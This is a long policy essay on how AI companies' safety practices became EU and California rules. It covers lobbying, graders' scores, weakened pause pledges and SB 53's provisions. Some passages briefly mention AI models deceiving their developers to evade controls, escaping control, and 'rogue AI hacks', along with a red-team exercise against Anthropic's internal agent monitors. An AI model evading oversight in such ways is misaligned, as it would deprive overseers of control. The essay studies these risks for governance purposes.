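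Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments, and found that both companies had asked, in identical words, for discrimination to be moved to the optional list. The chairs moved it in the third draft. A company now had to examine discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced abilities.

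The companies got what they asked for, but this does not prove that the chairs acted because they asked. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a protest letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, describes and disputes the chairs' own reasons. One was that companies could comply more easily if the code resembled safety frameworks that "many companies are already using." Another was that businesses that build products on a model are better placed to deal with discrimination. The chairs also read the AI Act as limiting systemic risk to dangers arising from a model's high-impact capabilities.

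The legal argument has some support in the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. But the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk can damage. The argument from existing frameworks is weaker. The letter's signers point out that all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited made no serious attempt to address human rights or child abuse material. Companies had left these subjects out of their own policies, and the chairs then used that omission as a reason to make the subjects optional in a public rule. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission to express "great concern."

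The final text restores part of what the third draft had removed. When signatories list the risks that a model might pose, they must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material, and then decide which of the listed risks are systemic. Only four risks automatically count as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model. Torchio and Goodger overlook the list of four when they write that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

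| Version | Third-party evaluation | Discrimination and other rights risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Independent expert testing before release | Large-scale discrimination always counts as systemic |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Evaluators can request "non-restrictive" access | Illegal discrimination always counts; other rights risks are "for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Companies find it harder to exempt themselves | Discrimination joins the optional risks |
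| Final text, July 2025 | Mandatory before release, with two exceptions | Companies must consider these risks but decide whether they are systemic |

### Copyright, paperwork and security

A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they acquired from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this reversed the burden of proof by making them show that they had complied. The third draft instead required companies to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. Torchio and Goodger criticize the final text because its main copyright measures cover only material that companies collect by crawling the web, and leave out sources such as users' posts on a company's own platform.

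The final paperwork requirements fell between the two sides' positions. The industry paper in the German register asked the chairs to drop twice-yearly reports on whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. The final text requires an assessment of both every year, or sooner if there are signs of a problem.

The paper also called the security rules too prescriptive and asked for more flexible ones. The rules in the final text are still quite specific. For example, signatories must encrypt the weights of unreleased models and keep a register of every device that stores a copy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, found the final code still too prescriptive. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the association said in a press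 release that the safety measures had become simpler but the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

Companies did better on what they must tell regulators before a release. Signatories must give the AI Office a full report on a model only when they put it on the market. Torchio and Goodger think regulators could therefore discover a dangerous ability too late. They also regret that the final text dropped earlier protections for whistleblowers. The chairs themselves considered existing legal protections too limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

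### Unequal access

The strongest complaint about the procedure concerns the workshops for companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 American companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total. About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops, and their representatives could not unmute themselves in the working group meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and the AI Office usually took up the ten with the most votes. Participants also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes of the company workshops that the organizers had promised. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

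Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied the charge, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the procedure, in which companies had dedicated workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

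A better defense is that companies have to apply the rules and know things that other participants do not. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

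Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and many of its sources are anonymous. Its best evidence is the pair of lobby papers, because anyone can compare the companies' request on discrimination with the published drafts. The study came out before the code was finished, so it does not cover what the companies lost or civil society won back in the last round.

Shortly before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Members of the European Parliament later protested to the Commission that most model providers had reportedly received the full final draft, although Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. If these accounts are right, the companies' advantage was greatest in the last round, when it mattered most, because in earlier rounds other participants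 could at least respond to a published draft.

The Commission also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Wavestone was helping Microsoft introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies and won a Microsoft partner award during the drafting. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank. Insiders said that the contractors prepared meetings and summarized written comments for the drafters.

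Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected consultancies with a commercial interest in the rules. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but can be a political problem even when they are legal. Nobody has shown that the contractors distorted a summary.

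### Refusing to sign as leverage

Because the code is voluntary, companies could also bargain over whether to sign it. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach." It announced in February 2025, five months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed away, so the drafters had to make enough concessions to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission added to this pressure by treating signatures as the measure of success, even though it could adopt the code without them.

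Most of the big companies signed the code. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that model providers had obtained important concessions and so had no excuse not to uphold the code.

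### What came from the companies' own frameworks

Much of the safety chapter resembles what frontier developers already did. Signatories must write a safety framework with risk tiers and matching safeguards, assess each model against it before release, and send the AI Office a model report. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft was based largely on companies' existing practices and voluntary international commitments. Companies still define their own tiers, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework.

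Even so, the final chapter goes beyond company frameworks in some respects. The clearest example is third-party evaluation, which OpenAI's framework leaves optional. Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and, in the yearly assessment, record any failures to follow it. They must also address the risk of harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's voluntary framework leaves out.

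The code also requires signatories to have a structured way to look for risks that nobody has thought of yet, which some company policies lacked. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (November 2025) found that Anthropic's policy set out no specific steps for spotting new kinds of risk before a release, although the company's adversarial testing could help. xAI's framework described no formal process for finding such risks.

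The definition of "state of the art" may matter more than any of these additions. The code requires frameworks to meet that standard, which Samwald and colleagues define as going "beyond best practice," so a signatory cannot defend a weak framework simply by showing that its rivals' frameworks are just as weak. But the AI Office needs experts who know what the state of the art is, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies.

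Following the code takes the most work for developers that have no safety framework to build on. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, three large Chinese developers that have not signed the code.

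## Judging whether a company practice is good enough to copy

The chairs who wrote the EU code started from what companies already did, then had to decide which practices should become public rules. Four questions help anyone who drafts a law this way: whether all the leading companies follow the practice, whether an outsider can verify it, whether there is evidence that it reduces harm, and which risks it leaves out. Several groups have graded AI companies' safety work, and their results are much more useful for the first two questions than for the third.

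### How many companies follow it

METR's comparison of 12 company frameworks, updated in December 2025, is the quickest way to see which practices are common. METR recorded which of nine elements each framework contained. All 12 companies described safeguards for releasing a model, and 11 described how they would protect model weights. Nine companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, so a law requiring such thresholds would create a new obligation only for Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA.

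METR does not score the frameworks, so a firm promise and a vague one count the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 documents for the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a company less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will." Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so Anthropic's score does not mean it does a third of what it should.

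Comparing the two assessments can change whether a practice seems good enough to copy. METR counted eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge these promises with phrases such as "as appropriate" and usually leave the final decision to their executives. Nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, so a drafter could copy those rules with more confidence.

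Both assessments cover only companies that have written a framework. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight had published none by November 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Whether "all the leading companies" follow a practice therefore depends on which companies the drafter counts as leading, and a law that changes little for Anthropic or OpenAI may change a lot for a company just behind them.

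### Whether an outsider can check it

The White House created no mechanism for monitoring the voluntary commitments it announced in 2023, which 16 companies had signed by 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

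A low score in this study does not prove that a company broke its word, because the researchers gave no credit for anything the company kept private. The clearest case is protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point and the average score was 17%. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but that is inconsistent with its company scores.) Wang and colleagues accept that a company can weaken its security by describing it in too much detail. A confidential check by a regulator or auditor makes more sense for this practice than a duty to publish.

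High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and initially agreed on 76% of them. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For instance, it was unclear exactly what "protecting children" required. Meta got the point for working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. If a legislator copied that promise into a statute, a court would have to interpret the same vague wording.

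The most recent grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew, judging against fixed standards and weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. In the table, the first two columns of results come from the institute, the third from Stelling and colleagues, and the last from Wang and colleagues.

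| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Framework score, 2025 | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | 67% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | Not graded | Not graded | 18% | 67% |
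| xAI | F | D | 16% | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | F | No framework | Did not sign |

The two older columns are mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The institute's grades also have limits. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and it had to assume that company reports were truthful. It could not assess how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Its overall grade also counts things a drafter has no reason to copy, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the method does not suit how it develops models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's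 *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

For a drafter, the grade for safety frameworks is more useful than the overall grade. But the institute took the indicators and much of the evidence for it from SaferAI, and its own reviewers did only the scoring, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems. The two do disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues rank these companies almost level, with Meta just ahead. They explain that they scored only written commitments and that Google DeepMind's were more hedged, while other graders also count things like published safety research.

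Some broken promises are easy to see from outside. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. Other failures show up only when a company gives outsiders access. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities that no one could have found by reading Anthropic's policy. Anthropic chose to allow this, but Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies commits to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A duty to publish a document is therefore much easier to verify than a duty to behave in a certain way, because checking behavior requires an inspector with a right of access.

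### Whether it reduces harm

None of these assessments measures whether a practice prevents harm. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company described a process, but not whether the process worked. They point out that a company could score well for having thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model. The institute has a category for current harms, but it relies heavily on safety benchmarks, and one of the institute's reviewers called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

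Direct evidence that a company practice prevents the worst harms is hard to get. Airlines and nuclear plants learned from accidents over decades, but the worst harms that AI companies plan for have not happened and might be impossible to undo. Drafters have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a test detects a dangerous ability and whether a safeguard withstands attacks.

This evidence exists for a few practices. For example, OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability and how often it refused trick requests. OpenAI produced these results itself, but they are the right kind of evidence. Trials that compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without an AI model are better, because they connect test scores to what a person could actually do. The institute tracks which companies run such trials. A legislator considering writing a company's threshold into law could ask to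 see one first.

OpenAI, by contrast, had an elaborate framework when it missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. The institute's reviewers similarly wrote that "detection is not prevention" about two popular research methods, studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning. Requiring a test does little good unless somebody also has to act on the result.

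Most practices in company frameworks plausibly help, but nobody has shown how much. Governments therefore have reason to copy the inexpensive ones first and to require companies to hand over the results needed to find out later.

### Which risks it leaves out

Companies mostly agree on which dangers belong in a framework. In METR's comparison, 11 of the 12 covered biological or chemical weapons and 10 named cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered manipulation, and only Cohere and NVIDIA covered unlawful discrimination. Harm to a chatbot's own users does not appear, though families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. A law that copies the companies' list has the same gaps, which is how discrimination became optional in the third draft of the EU code.

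The frameworks are also weak on unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on whether they had a way to find such risks, and gave eight of them zero and the other four 10%. The median score for plans to deal with a model that escapes its developer's control was only 6%. Companies tended to describe research they hoped to do.

Companies seldom explain why they leave a risk out of their policies. Cohere is an exception, excluding the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves without human control because it considers the research on that risk immature. Anthropic gave no reason when it removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February 2026, although cyber had never been a full category there. About six weeks later, it restricted the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. A drafter who had copied Anthropic's list in March would have left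 out hacking, which dominated the policy debate in May.

### Companies change their own rules

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026.

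Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. The first was that the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

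Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and an outside party still reviews each year whether it follows its main procedures. But it gave up promises about the future. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, instead of promising this itself. In exchange, it promised a risk report every three to six months, including on some models it uses only internally, and a public list of safety goals that it does not regard as binding.

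The promise to pause had always been weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," but the second version also let it do so if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that many people still took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The two at first disliked the change, then came to prefer it to a commitment the company would not have honored. They mainly worry that other companies will use it as an excuse and that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework." They also argue that if no company can reasonably stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its 2026 proposal for a federal agency that could bar releases goes in that direction.

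OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also has an exception that lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI presents the exception as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape." Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. These four conditions are stricter than those of Anthropic's old exception, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

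Google DeepMind and xAI changed their safety policies with less explanation, according to Stelling and colleagues, who compared successive versions of both. Google DeepMind replaced the three named internal councils that reviewed its decisions with an unnamed "appropriate governance function." It also began allowing itself to justify a release by arguing that the model added little risk compared with competitors' models. xAI had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. Six months later, it said only that it "may" notify them, and it no longer promised outside testing. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can change its public wording without changing what it does, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done so unless it gives a reason for the change.

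By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

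Frequent changes to company policies are awkward for a legislature, which may take a year to pass a bill. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them released between February and July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties, and OpenAI says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company can therefore drop a voluntary promise without breaking the law, unless the law limits such changes.

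### What a law adds to a practice that companies already follow

When most companies already follow a practice, counting only those that would change their behavior on the day a law takes effect understates the value of requiring it. Suppose four of five frontier developers already test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. A law requiring the test would change only one company's behavior on its first day, so by that measure it would seem to achieve little for the trouble of passing it.

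Now suppose that, without the law, each of the four has a 20% chance every year of dropping the test. On average, 3.2 of them would still be testing after one year (4 × 0.8), about 2.6 after two years and about 2 after three. With a law that everyone obeys, all five companies would be testing after three years. The law would then account for about three companies' tests, because it made the fifth company start and kept about two others from quitting.

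The result depends heavily on the assumed 20% yearly chance that a company quits testing. If the chance were 2%, the law would preserve only about a quarter of one company's testing by the third year, and nearly all its value would come from making the fifth company test. At about 9%, preventing companies from quitting and adding the fifth company would matter equally in the third year. A drafter can't know the real number but can get a hint from the history of each practice. Companies have backed away from promises to pause, since pausing could make them lose their position in the market. They are more likely to keep running a test without a law if it is cheap and brings good publicity.

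The example also assumes that each company decides independently, which is probably too optimistic. Under OpenAI's exception, one company's lapse gives another permission to relax. If the first company to quit makes the others more likely to follow, the practice can disappear much faster than calculated, and a law that keeps the first company from quitting is more valuable. However, the law protects only what it requires. If the four companies spend ten weeks on the test and the law requires only two, they can all cut eight weeks without breaking it.

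### Freezing the lowest common denominator

The main objection to copying is that legislators who enact only what every company already accepts will set the standard at the level of the least careful one, and companies that do more will have no legal reason to continue. SaferAI's grades suggest that this level would be low. If "common practice" means the median framework, the standard would score 18% on SaferAI's scale.

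Defenders of a low floor can answer that a modest duty is worth more than an ambitious promise if only the duty is checked. The evidence from voluntary promises supports them. Of the 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their model weights, 11 published nothing to show that they had. Anthropic's promise to pause was the most ambitious in the industry, but the company dropped it when it thought that keeping it might be expensive. A duty to publish test results before a release would have been less ambitious, but a regulator could have enforced it.

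Copying a company practice into law as a minimum standard works only if someone checks that companies meet it and the standard is high enough to matter. A weak legal test of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons could be worse than no law, because the public may believe the problem is under control.

Legislators can also copy the industry's best practice instead of its typical one. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the strongest provision any of the 12 had written on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in how companies govern themselves, where the best provisions together reach 75% and the median is 20%. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, promises outside audits every year. OpenAI's board can reverse its executives' safety decisions. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and promises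 not to retaliate. It is harder for other companies to call these measures impossible if one company can do them.

Regulators have reason for some caution, because 24 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the leading five. A developer whose models are not yet dangerous can promise strict safeguards without giving up much, so its promise is weak evidence that a frontier company could maintain them.

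The same approach fails for measuring risk and deciding how much of it is acceptable. The industry's best provisions score only 28% in these areas, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify. A legislator who copied even the best of today's thresholds would be writing into law a method that the companies have not yet worked out.

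## Choosing the legal form: California's SB 53 and its alternatives

Legislators who want to require a company practice must decide whether each company, a standards body, the courts, a group of drafters or a licensing agency will write the details. In S.B. 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, California left most of the details to the companies. Congress may do the same. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify S.B. 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

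### Five ways to write a practice into law

Suppose a legislature wants companies to test new models for the ability to help make biological weapons. Under a publish-and-follow duty, each company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company chooses the test and the score that counts as dangerous. The state can act if the company publishes nothing or breaks its own rules, but not because the rules are poor.

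A law can instead refer to outside standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), or to "industry-consensus best practices." A standards body decides what the standards contain, while the companies together determine the best practices through what most of them do. Either can change without a new vote, which keeps the law current but means legislators no longer control its content.

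A reasonableness standard requires a company to take reasonable care, and a regulator or court judges whether it did. New York's legislature chose this form in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before later amendments. That version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Forum classifies the ban as "strict liability," but that term normally means liability no matter how careful the company was, whereas New York's test depended on whether the risk was unreasonable.

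A code of practice, like the European Union's, leaves the content to appointed drafters. A company may ignore the code, but it must then show that its own methods comply with the broader law.

Under a licensing or release-approval law, an agency decides whether a company may release a model, or even train it. The United States has no such law for AI, but it has other powers over models. On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS.

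| Form | Who decides the content | When the state can act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish-and-follow duty | Each company | When a company publishes nothing or breaks its own rules |
| Reference to outside standards | A standards body, or the industry collectively | When a company departs from the standard |
| Reasonableness standard | A regulator and, in the end, a court | When a company has been careless, whatever its policy |
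| Code of practice | Appointed drafters, after consulting industry and others | When a company neither follows the code nor proves compliance in another way |
| Licence or release approval | A government agency | Before the company goes ahead |

Legislators can combine these forms. S.B. 53 is mostly a publish-and-follow duty, with a weak reference to outside standards inside it.

### What S.B. 53 requires

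SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers must include later fine-tuning and other significant changes in that total, so a company can pass the threshold by improving an older model. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "large frontier developers," whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

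Outsiders have trouble telling which models exceed SB 53's threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model does. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cite estimates that a few already had by October 2025. Those estimates are probably right, since CSIS lists three models above the threshold as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. None of Anthropic's models is on that list, yet Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law. Singer and Phillips-Robins also point out that the threshold misses some risky models, such as DeepSeek's, which U.S. government tests had found far easier to hijack than American ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

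A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. It must explain how it:

- sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities
- applies safeguards when a model might pose a catastrophic risk
- reviews its tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- manages the risks of that internal use, including a model that evades oversight
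- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased model weights
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- revises the framework
- makes sure its own staff carry the framework out
- incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices

SB 53 lists the subjects a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address them. A developer has to describe its thresholds but can set them where it likes, and its approach to outside evaluators can involve very few of them. The subjects concern only catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A framework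 can therefore satisfy the law while ignoring discrimination or harm to a chatbot's users.

Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, which is exempt from public records requests. Developers may leave trade secrets and security details out of what they publish if they describe the kind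 of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury resulting from a developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

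A hack that costs its victim $100 million but injures nobody falls outside the first three definitions. That gap has already affected a real case. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the hack involving an OpenAI model, and that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. The EU code, by contrast, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

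S.B. 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who spots a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which S.B. 53 leaves in place.

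Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be fined if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework. A smaller developer that hides an incident also breaks the law, but the penalty clause doesn't cover it. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

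### What the law took from the companies

The legislature openly drew on company practice in SB 53. It wrote in the bill's findings that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalize what Anthropic and many other companies were already doing. Four provisions show how closely the law follows company practice and where it departs from it.

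| S.B. 53 | Company practice | What the law changes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework with thresholds and safeguards | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Breaking the framework becomes a violation, but the company still sets the thresholds |
| Publish a report with each new model | System cards | The report must come out by the day of release |
| Anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its policy | Staff can go to court if the company retaliates |
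| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Anthropic's risk reports, every three to six months | The state receives the summaries in confidence |

The match is sometimes exact, in that a developer can comply with the duty to publish a report by putting the required information in a system card. In the last row the law came first. Governor Newsom signed S.B. 53 five months before Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026. Williams and Freund consider the contents of these reports broadly consistent with what the law requires. However, Anthropic publishes its reports with some redactions, while the public never sees the summaries that developers send to the state.

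For companies that already followed these practices, the law mainly adds the threat of a penalty. It requires more of companies that did not. Lam Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025) gives the example of xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing.

### The company writes its own rule

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls S.B. 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for a federal law. It objects that the law sets no minimum quality for a framework, provides no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, and lets a company drop a promise by publishing a new policy. The law also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model it has already released.

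ARI argues that, with no minimum in place, a company could lawfully publish a framework saying it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This probably goes too far. S.B. 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," and the attorney general could argue that a statement of indifference contains no such protocols. But a company could meet the definition with a few thin protocols, for example by setting a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years.

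The objection about checking compliance is harder to answer. ARI expects the attorney general to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. An earlier draft required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passage. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion, describing what the law provides as "disclosure of intentions." On a scale that starts at 0, it gives the law 1 for accountability, because the law requires no audit, and 1 for safety, mainly because the law doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Its two zeros matter less. One is for ignoring the quality and ownership of training data, which a law about catastrophic risk has little reason to cover.

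The duty to comply also penalizes companies more for precise promises than for vague ones. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. It judged the risk from this and some other lapses to be minimal. If a company had put that deadline in its S.B. 53 framework, the same delay would have broken the law. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend promising to test "regularly" instead, since a three-day delay would not break that promise.

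In its legal framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce them. This sounds firm but is hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable and whether a model has crossed a threshold. To prove a violation, California would more or less need a record showing that OpenAI concluded the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept vague commitments.

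The frameworks that companies have published since the law passed give the critics some support. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The law may well have prompted companies to publish more detail, but it gave them no reason to make stronger commitments.

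### Arguments for leaving the content open

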